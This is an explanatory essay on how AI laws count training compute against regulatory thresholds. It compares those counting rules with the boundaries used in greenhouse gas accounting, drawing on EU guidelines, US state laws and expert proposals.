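# What emissions accounting teaches about reporting compute for AI regulation

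## What compute thresholds count and how emissions accounts are drawn up

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a law presumes that an AI model needs extra scrutiny. "Compute" means the amount of calculation that hardware does to build or run an AI model. The European Union, California and New York have all written such a number into law, and a developer whose model crosses it takes on duties such as publishing a safety framework, testing the model or reporting incidents. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on which calculations are counted. After first training a model, a lab may retrain part of it, train it on text that another model wrote, abandon failed attempts, and run the finished product for millions of people every day. The laws specify how to count some of this compute but leave much unresolved.

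This kind of question came up much earlier in emissions accounting, the practice of working out how much greenhouse gas to attribute to a company or a product. A carmaker can report only the gas it burns in its own factory, or it can add the coal burned to generate its electricity or the petrol its customers will burn. Each addition changes the total enormously. Companies, campaigners and standard-setters have argued for more than twenty years over the boundary, the rule for which activities an account includes. The field now has written standards, unresolved disputes and documented gaming. AI regulators have only a few years of practice, so emissions accounting seems an obvious place to look for lessons. Few published works draw the comparison, and its usefulness depends on how alike emissions and compute are.

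### How developers make a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pre-training, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this "large pre-training run" as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it.

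Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. The developer continues training on narrower material, using either worked examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning, and outside companies can do it too. Some of the training material may be synthetic data, which is generated by AI models. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model.

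Pre-training used to take far more compute than the training that followed it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%. Their estimates predate the "reasoning" models that labs began to release in late 2024, which undergo long reinforcement learning, so the 1% figure is no longer a reliable guide. The final training run consists of the pre-training and post-training that produced the released model, and excludes earlier experiments.

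After a model is released, it is used for inference, which means running it to produce outputs. A single request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that the total for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU's AI Act, a revoked US order and an emerging British code, all of which attach their obligations to training and none to total inference compute.

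### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and in practice one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two of them. People often confuse the FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The thresholds in this field mostly concern the total number of operations, not the speed.

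Heim and Koessler illustrate the scale with the NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI work a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full capacity, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main threshold, in a week, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips at full capacity. In practice it would need about twice as many, because chips in a training cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

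The European Commission accepts two ways of arriving at the number. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak they achieved. The other starts from the model. For many large language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its guess, and in about four more when the computer works out how to correct it. One of the Commission's own examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after roughly 17 trillion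 tokens.

Both formulas give a reasonable estimate for a single, well-defined run, but they don't specify which runs a developer should include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates usually cover only the last pre-training run. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also reports a need for standardised methods.

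### Why lawmakers use training compute

Lawmakers set compute thresholds because they are concerned with what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, describes cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". According to the same recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market. A rule that applies before release therefore has to rely on something people can know by then.

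The empirical basis for compute thresholds is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and parameters. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. The European Commission adds that compute is convenient because it is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples, so one number can replace two.

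Heim and Koessler offer the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argue that compute tracks risk because more capable models can do more damage if misused, and because more people will rely on them. Compute is also easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and have good reason to, because they need to plan their use of tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check usage without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated the hardware bill at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call an optimistic rental price. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model that meets the 10^25 threshold in the tens of millions. Part of that gap may come from different accounting boundaries,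 because Heim and Koessler's figure excludes staff and all compute beyond pre-training.

Their remaining argument is that compute is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but a developer who trains with less compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. That is true, but a developer who uses the same amount of compute and reports part of it under another model's name or as research gives up no capability. So compute is hard to game only once somebody has defined what counts. Outside checking has a similar gap. A cloud provider can see how many operations a customer's chips performed, but the customer holds the records of which model they were for and whether the run failed.

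Even a perfect count of compute would predict danger only loosely. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, each imperfectly. These imperfections compound. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5. Capabilities can also jump suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic, and that performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partial success, but regulators often need to know whether a model can succeed completely.

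The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have been equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a fixed number of FLOP achieves as much after a year as two and a half times that number did before, so a fixed threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models. Ansari goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", because developers now get much of a model's ability from letting it work longer on each problem and from the software tools around it. This is a serious objection to using compute as a measure of capability, but a weaker one to using it as a first filter, which is all that Heim and Koessler recommend. They would use the threshold to decide which models get a closer look, and tests of the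 model to decide what happens next. Ansari would also keep the threshold as a pre-screen.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The AI Act text in force, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page on 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk". The lower threshold comes from Commission guidelines rather than the Act and is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from July, gives the 10^23 figure as current.

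Both thresholds have exceptions. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. For the lower threshold, the Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. This model exceeds the threshold but is not a general-purpose model.

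The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, at first without fines for providers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

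In the United States, state governments have taken over from the federal government in setting compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the world's first compute threshold, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of company size. The New York and Illinois dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

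| Rule and status | Compute figure | Whom it covers | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51. In force. | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Commission guidelines under the AI Act. Not binding on providers. | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, text-to-image or text-to-video output | The same | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
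| California SB 53. In force since January 2026. | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Developers of such models, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act. Applies from 1 January 2027. | More than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
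| Illinois SB 315. Takes effect at the start of 2027. | Similar in design to the California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110. Revoked January 2025. | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Companies developing such models | Notice to the government, reports on the security of model weights, results of adversarial testing |

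Congress may add to this list. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

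California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the two also cover different compute. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU counts cumulative training compute, which includes all compute meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. Recital 111 gives synthetic data generation as an example. A lab that used a lot of compute to generate synthetic training data could therefore report a larger total in the EU than in California for the same model. Experts and EU governments have urged an update to the level of the EU threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one as of April, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

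### How a company or a product gets a carbon figure

Most companies that publish their emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose corporate standard the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development issued in 2001 and revised in 2004. A company first decides how to count emissions from operations it partly owns. If it holds 40% of a joint venture, it can count 40% of the venture's emissions (the equity-share approach), or it can count all emissions from operations it controls and none from the rest. This choice, made before any measurement, can greatly change the total it reports.

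The company then sorts its emissions into three scopes. For an industrial bakery, Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources it owns or controls, such as its gas ovens and vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, both upstream and downstream, including emissions from fertiliser used on the wheat, hauliers, staff commuting and stale bread in landfill. A separate 2011 standard divides Scope 3 into fifteen categories. For many companies, Scope 3 is by far the largest part of the footprint and the part they know least about. The 2004 standard requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 but makes Scope 3 optional.

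The arithmetic resembles the compute formulas. The accountant multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor. For example, burning 10,000 kilowatt-hours of natural gas, at about 0.18 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, emits about 1.8 tonnes. The accountant converts other gases to their CO2 equivalent based on how much they warm the planet, counting a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of CO2 over a century.

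Scopes overlap between companies on purpose. The same emissions can be Scope 1 for the power station, Scope 2 for the bakery and Scope 3 for the supermarket. The designers wanted each company to see the emissions it could influence, and accepted that adding up all the companies' totals would count the same gas several times.

Life-cycle assessment, or LCA, starts from a product instead. It adds up the product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal, using a method set out in the international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. Before collecting any data, the practitioner has to choose a system boundary and a functional unit. The system boundary is the set of stages the study covers. A "cradle-to-gate" study stops when the product leaves the factory, while a "cradle-to-grave" study continues through use and disposal. The functional unit is the amount of service to which the practitioner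 assigns the burdens, and without it comparisons easily go wrong. Suppose one tin of paint causes 10 kilograms of emissions and protects a wall for five years, while another causes 20 kilograms and lasts fifteen. The first causes half the emissions per tin, but protecting the wall for fifteen years takes three tins of it, which cause 30 kilograms of emissions, compared with 20 for the second paint.

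Emissions are also hard to assign when one process yields several products. A dairy cow, for example, produces both milk and beef. Dividing the cow's emissions between the two is called allocation. Practitioners can do it by weight, energy content or market price, and each method gives a different answer.

Much of this carries over to AI, though loosely in places. The EU's measure of cumulative training compute closely resembles a cradle-to-gate study of one model, with the gate at deployment and the use phase left out. Compute that somebody else spent, on a base model that a developer downloads or a teacher model whose outputs it buys, resembles upstream Scope 3. One pre-trained model that becomes five products raises something like the cow problem of dividing a shared total among several products. The line between Scope 1 and Scope 2 depends on who owns the source of the emissions. It has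 no good counterpart where a developer rents its chips, since a rented chip trains a model as well as one the developer owns. A compute threshold also has no functional unit, so it compares raw totals for models that may do very different jobs.

### Where a FLOP differs from a tonne

A tonne of CO2 traps the same heat whatever activity emitted it, and whether the steel it helped make was sold or scrapped, so emissions accountants have a strong reason to count every tonne. Compute does no direct harm apart from the effects of the electricity it uses. It matters to these laws only as a sign that a model may be capable, and some FLOP are much better signs than others. A training run that crashes and leaves nothing behind, for example, uses compute without making any model more capable, unless the engineers learn something from it. Counting all compute therefore needs a separate argument from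 the one for counting all emissions.

Carbon accounts weight each gas, such as methane, by its warming effect. The European Commission, by contrast, tells AI providers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and there is no accepted way to convert pre-training and reinforcement learning operations into a common unit of capability. Such a conversion would be far harder to establish than the one for gases, because the capability gained from a FLOP changes with every improvement in method, while methane's warming effect is physical and changes little from one decade to the next.

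Tonnes also add up, so two factories that emit 6,000 tonnes each do the same damage to the climate as one that emits 12,000. But two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 1.2 × 10^25, and the EU presumes systemic risk only for the larger one. Double counting therefore means something different for compute. If two companies both claim responsibility for the same tonne, the sum of their accounts overstates the emissions that affect the climate. If two products descend from one pre-training run, each has the abilities that the run created, so it is correct to enter the run's full compute in both accounts. Following carbon accounting rules here could mislead, because splitting the compute between the two, as an LCA practitioner splits a cow's emissions between milk and beef, would make each model look weaker than it is.

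A company normally compiles its emissions inventory from bills and meter readings after the year has ended, but the European Commission expects a provider to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins. It also expects the provider to give notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Part of any compute account is therefore a forecast, and a developer may have to decide how to classify an experiment before knowing how it will turn out.

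The last difference is in how rules use the numbers. Many carbon rules put a price on every tonne. In the EU's emissions trading system, a power plant must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits, so a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes saves 1,000 allowances by under-reporting by 1%, and a plant half its size saves 500. The incentive to under-report is modest and proportional to a plant's emissions. With a compute threshold, a developer at 3 × 10^25 FLOP gains nothing by under-reporting by 1%, while one at 1.005 × 10^25 escapes the presumption altogether. Most developers therefore have almost no incentive to argue over the accounting boundary, but the few close to the threshold have a very large one.

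Carbon regulation also uses single thresholds. The EU's emissions trading system covers combustion plants above 20 megawatts of heat input, and the reporting programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency set up in 2009 applied to most kinds of facility that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. How companies behaved near these thresholds is more directly relevant to AI law than how they behaved under a price per tonne.

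## The case for counting only the compute that shaped the released model

Lawmakers base thresholds on compute because they use it to predict what a model can do. The abilities a model gains in training are stored in its parameters, so a calculation made before release can affect those abilities only if it helped set the parameters. Supporters of a narrow count would therefore exclude any calculation that did not.

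Suppose two labs release models with identical parameters. The first lab trained its model in a single run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The second abandoned two attempts of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each before training its model in a run of 6 × 10^24. If all of this compute counts, the second lab's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's main threshold, while the first lab's is well below it. The second lab would cross the threshold only because it had bad luck with its earlier attempts, even though users could not tell the two models apart.

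A narrow count is also easier to check. Anyone who knows a model's parameters and training tokens can calculate its pre-training compute in one line and check whether the model performs about as well as that figure suggests. An abandoned experiment leaves no released model to compare with the reported figure. According to *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, hardware logs give a total for the chips but cannot show which technique used which FLOP. Under a broad count, two labs with the same final run could also report very different totals because one assigns its exploratory work to the model and the other to a central research budget.

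A narrow count also avoids arguments about motive. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training done for safety, because it is often hard to separate from training that adds capability. A developer's intentions don't affect whether a calculation changed the model's parameters.

### Three versions of the narrow count

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI developers, makes the narrowest version of this case in its 2024 brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The Forum would leave out discarded branches, meaning versions of a model that the developer tried and dropped, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". It would also leave out recomputation. Correcting a model's guess requires intermediate results from that guess, and when computer memory is short, developers often delete these results and calculate them again, which adds operations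 without improving the model.

Several of the Forum's other recommendations define what counts as one model. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would be two models even if they always run together. If a developer joins several models and trains the result further, the result would be one model and all the compute would count. When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Most of these recommendations reduce the total or the number of reports, which suits the Forum's members, but that doesn't weaken the reasoning about discarded branches and recomputation.

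The Forum's brief does not address the compute used to produce training material, which can be most of the total. Erben and colleagues cover it with a rule they call R1, under which a developer counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it updates the model's parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Making a standard dataset that other developers could reuse does not count.

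The experts test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, then trained its neural network to imitate the better moves it found. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and the training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would therefore have captured roughly 1/540 of this compute. R1 includes the search because its results were tailored to the program's play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training anything else. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but by the same logic R1 would include the compute that today's reasoning models use to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

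Their other case concerns auxiliary models, which help to train the main one. The Allen Institute for AI adjusted its Tülu 405B model to prefer good answers to bad ones. It collected answers from a pool of outside models and from the model itself, had another capable model grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. It then calculated the probability that the model's starting version assigned to each answer, and used those probabilities as a reference point during training. The experts leave out the answers, grades and pairs, since another developer could reuse them. They include the probabilities, which are useless for any other model. Including them makes little difference here, because the probabilities and the training step together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model.

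The experts class the Tülu answers as reusable and AlphaGo Zero's moves as not, even though some of the Tülu answers also came from the model under training and so depended on its current state. The difference is how much value the material would lose if used to train another model, which is a matter of degree. A developer and a regulator could disagree about that in good faith, and the answer could greatly change how much compute is counted if a lab uses most of its compute to generate training material. The narrow count is hard to dispute mainly in its narrowest form, which would have missed nearly all the compute behind AlphaGo Zero.

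The European Commission adopted the broadest version in July 2025. As a general rule, providers should account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". That includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, which R1 leaves out. The Commission had little choice about including it, since Recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their rule conflicts with the recital on this point.

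Even so, the Commission's exclusions share much of the logic of the narrower versions. Providers may leave out testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), recomputation, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers. They may also leave out the training of teacher models used in distillation, and experiments that improved the model only through what engineers learned. Counting tests would have been perverse, because a developer near the threshold could have avoided regulation by testing less.

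A hypothetical model shows how much the versions can differ. Its parameter updates took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, its own attempts at reinforcement learning tasks 3 × 10^24, private but reusable synthetic data 2 × 10^24, and an abandoned branch 4 × 10^24. The Forum's brief does not mention the attempts, so its count is 6 × 10^24 or more, depending on interpretation. R1 gives 9 × 10^24, and the Commission's rule gives 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. All four items total 1.5 × 10^25.

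### Why the EU uses two definitions

The European Commission applies its broad rule only to models that have systemic risk, or that a provider is assessing for that risk. For all other models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which is close to the Forum's count. The model in the example above could therefore have one official figure for the 10^23 threshold and a larger one for the 10^25 threshold.

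The Commission does not explain the split, but its guidelines suggest a few reasons. The AI Act ties the 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which the recital describes broadly. The Commission set the 10^23 threshold itself, so it was free to define what that threshold measures. Many more companies, including some small ones, have to check whether they exceed the lower threshold, and the Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check". A provider can work out the compute used for parameter updates from the size of the model and its training data.

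The Commission also chose its threshold of 10^23 FLOP by using formulas of this kind to estimate the compute for models with roughly a billion parameters. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it had then asked providers to add synthetic data and everything else, it would have been comparing a broad count with a threshold calibrated on a narrow one. Any regulator that widened the boundary without changing the threshold would have the same problem.

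The split between a simple count and a broad one adds very little work for most providers. A company whose model took 10^24 FLOP knows that generating synthetic data could not plausibly bring the total to 10^25, so it can stop at the simple count. The broad count matters to companies already near the higher threshold, and they are likely to have the staff to produce it.

### Tracing synthetic data to a model

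Industry's main practical objection to the broader count concerns synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* argues that there is no direct connection between the compute used to generate such data and the data that ends up in a large pre-training run. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry in June 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister. A lab might generate many worked mathematics problems, filter out most of them, and mix the rest with web text. Microsoft considers it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the data that remains, and it asked for the requirement to be dropped.

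The Commission kept the requirement in the final guidelines a month later but answered part of the objection. Providers count the compute for all the private data they generated for training, including samples they discarded, so they don't have to work out which ones they kept. They need only a record of the generation job. This does not solve the problem of a dataset made before anyone knew which model would use it, or one used for several models.

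Microsoft's objection is therefore more persuasive about attribution than about measurement, since a company can log how long its chips spent generating data. Outsiders would find this compute much harder to measure. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A provider that left this compute out would be unlikely to be caught by anyone who examined only the data.

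### Why binding emissions rules start at the factory gate

Emissions rules with legal force mostly cover a narrow set of emissions too. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, a steelworks hands in allowances for the gas that leaves its own site but not for the electricity it buys, because the power station has already handed in allowances for those emissions. If both had to, the same tonne would require two allowances. A site's operator also controls the furnaces and holds the fuel records, and an inspector knows where to go. A company's Scope 3 figure, by contrast, often depends on suppliers' estimates or industry averages, which may be tolerable in a voluntary report but are a weak basis for a fine.

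The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program relies largely on the same approach. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) lists its main reporters as industrial sites whose direct emissions reach the 25,000-tonne threshold, suppliers whose fuel or industrial gas would emit that much if burned or released, and sites that inject CO2 underground. About 8,200 large emitters report each year, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). The suppliers are an exception to the facility rule, since a refinery has to report the emissions its fuel will produce in other people's cars. This is practical because refineries keep sales records, while millions of drivers don't measure their exhaust. The programme puts no price on emissions, so it does little harm if the same tonne appears in both a supplier's report and a power station's.

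Both regimes count emissions where someone has good records, and the same approach to compute favours counting the final training run. The worry about charging twice does not carry over to compute, but a more serious problem is that compute left out of one model's account may not be counted in any other. With emissions, the power station's account includes the emissions from electricity that are missing from the steelworks' account, so narrow accounts for individual sites can add up to nearly full coverage. An abandoned training run, however, belongs to no released model, and under R1 the compute used to make a reusable synthetic dataset is left out of the account of every model trained on it.

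The US programme's future is uncertain. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of source. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026. Chemnick reported that the agency expected to have finished the repeal by then. Environmental groups challenged the delay in court in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026). In August, *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Santarsiero and Braun, 2026) still described the overhaul as yet to come. Some states are expanding their own reporting, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond describes in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG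 Reporting*. A facility-based boundary makes a programme easier to run, but it has not stopped the government from trying to dismantle this one.

### When costs move outside the line

The main objection to a narrow count is that developers will shift compute to activities it excludes. Erben and colleagues concede that every definition creates an incentive to build models that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, similarly said in the Commission's 2025 consultation that various methods could undermine a training-compute figure.

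The obvious way to lower the count under R1 is to turn training into data production. A developer could have one model generate and filter a large body of worked solutions, save them as a dataset, and train a new model on it. The compute used to generate the solutions would then be excluded from the new model's count. AlphaGo Zero suggests that this method has a limit, because material tailored to one model may be much less useful to another, and the developer would lose capability by switching. But R1 exempts material precisely when it transfers well, so the exemption is available where moving compute into data production harms the final model least.

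If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default record the largest single figure, 10^25, rather than the total, 10^26, because the abilities of the ten do not simply add up. They recognise that a developer could also hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they knew of no evidence that this would become common and would reconsider if some appeared. The Commission prevented this in advance by counting the compute used to train all the weights that go into the combined model.

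The usual reply is that regulators can change which compute counts if developers shift it into excluded activities. The Commission says its list of exclusions "may change as technology evolves", and it can amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation. Meanwhile, it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Carbon regulation offers a precedent. The EU first priced emissions only at European sites, which gave manufacturers a reason to make cement or steel elsewhere and import it, and later extended the carbon price to the emissions from producing those imports. But the trading system began in 2005 and the charge on imports applies from 2026. Methods for training AI models can change substantially in a year, and Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different had they written them a year earlier.

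To redraw the boundary in time, a regulator also has to notice that compute has moved outside it. A developer that reports only the compute inside a narrow boundary does not show how much it uses outside it. Frequent changes cause a different problem, because a company might plan a model around a technique that does not count and find that the definition has changed between training and release.

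Companies will probably also resist a revision that raises their figures, as the US oil and gas industry has done. Santarsiero and Braun found that many oil and gas companies publicly urged EPA to keep the reporting programme, while the industry pressed privately for more than a year to weaken a revised rule on methane. The rule still concerns emissions from the companies' own operations, but one industry consultant predicted that its new methodology would raise some companies' reported methane to four to ten times the previous figure.

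## The case for counting everything spent on the project

A regulator that counts only some of the work has to keep checking where developers have put the rest. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly all of it from the start. They argue that developers will move work into whatever category a rule leaves out. They object in particular to the Frontier Model Forum's advice to exclude recomputation and discarded branches. Like the Forum's members, they have a stake in the debate. Schreier worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI and funded his co-authors' fellowships.

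### The seven principles

The main principle is to count all the technical cost and compute that go into developing a model. Development means curating data, training, building the software around the model, and testing. It excludes staff labour, operations and buying hardware.

Casper and colleagues reject three common reasons for leaving compute out of the total. The first is that the calculation was unnecessary in theory. For example, some training methods switch off random parts of the model, so the chips perform many multiplications by zero, but developers use those methods because they improve the model. The second is that the work happened outside the final training run, as with preparing a dataset or training a teacher model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher. The third is that the released model does not descend from the work. They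 respond that developers often train several versions and pick the best, and that training the rejected versions is part of finding it.

All 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the earlier hypothetical model would count here, including its abandoned branch.

The second principle exempts open resources that a developer gets free from others, such as a downloaded model or dataset. The compute that went into them may be unknown, and since anyone can download them, they add nothing to what the rest of the world can already do. Anything the developer buys still counts. But the exemption would let a lab publish its own half-finished model, download it again and start the count from zero. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count a resource that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the new project began. They also define "developer" to include companies in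 formal partnership, so two firms with a contract could not avoid the count by splitting the work.

Even a six-month wait would put the lab at a disadvantage. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a rival who starts fresh six months later gets about 1.6 times as much from each FLOP as the lab did. The lab would also have given its base model to every competitor. Models released by someone else leave a larger gap. A developer could download one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, add 10^24 FLOP of its own and report only the 10^24. Casper and colleagues note that regulators may want a separate rule for this.

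Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of the training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. They share Erben and colleagues' worry that safety work is hard to separate from capability work, but would deal with it by making the developer justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check. This could be awkward for testing. A test of whether a model can write malware measures both a danger and a skill, and the developer would have to argue that it served only to measure the danger. The European Commission's rule, which lets providers leave out all testing, is easier to apply.

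The other four principles concern measurement and the design of thresholds:

- Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, as when they query another company's model and cannot see how much compute each answer took.
- They must produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
- Cost and compute should each have their own threshold, and crossing either one should trigger the rules.
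- Regulators should revise the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The cost threshold exists because developers can trade money for compute. For example, they can pay people to write training data, which takes almost no compute, instead of generating it by machine, which is cheaper but takes a lot. A purchase also leaves an invoice, even when the compute used to produce what was bought is unknown. But the definition of development weakens this safeguard. If staff labour doesn't count, a lab could hire its data writers instead of paying a supplier, and the expense might be left out of the total.

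A broad count will sometimes catch a model only because its developer had bad luck. How much that matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If it only triggers a closer look, a developer whose model is caught by mistake has to do some paperwork and testing, while a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may get no scrutiny. The more serious problem is that a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to run fewer experiments, including those that help it understand its model but don't qualify as pure safety work.

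### Why companies count emissions they do not control

Emissions accounting adopted a broad boundary for much the same reason. A company that closes its factory and buys the same goods from a contractor cuts its Scope 1 and 2 emissions without helping the climate. The contractor should then report those emissions, but the designers of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol knew that many suppliers wouldn't. *Scope 3* (2024), a critical policy review from the Washington firm Green Strategies, calls Scope 3 a "work-around" that gave somebody responsibility for these unreported emissions. The idea began inside industry. Pankaj Bhatia of the World Resources Institute said in a discussion hosted by the Environmental Law Institute that the oil company BP had used the scopes internally before the Protocol introduced them in 2001.

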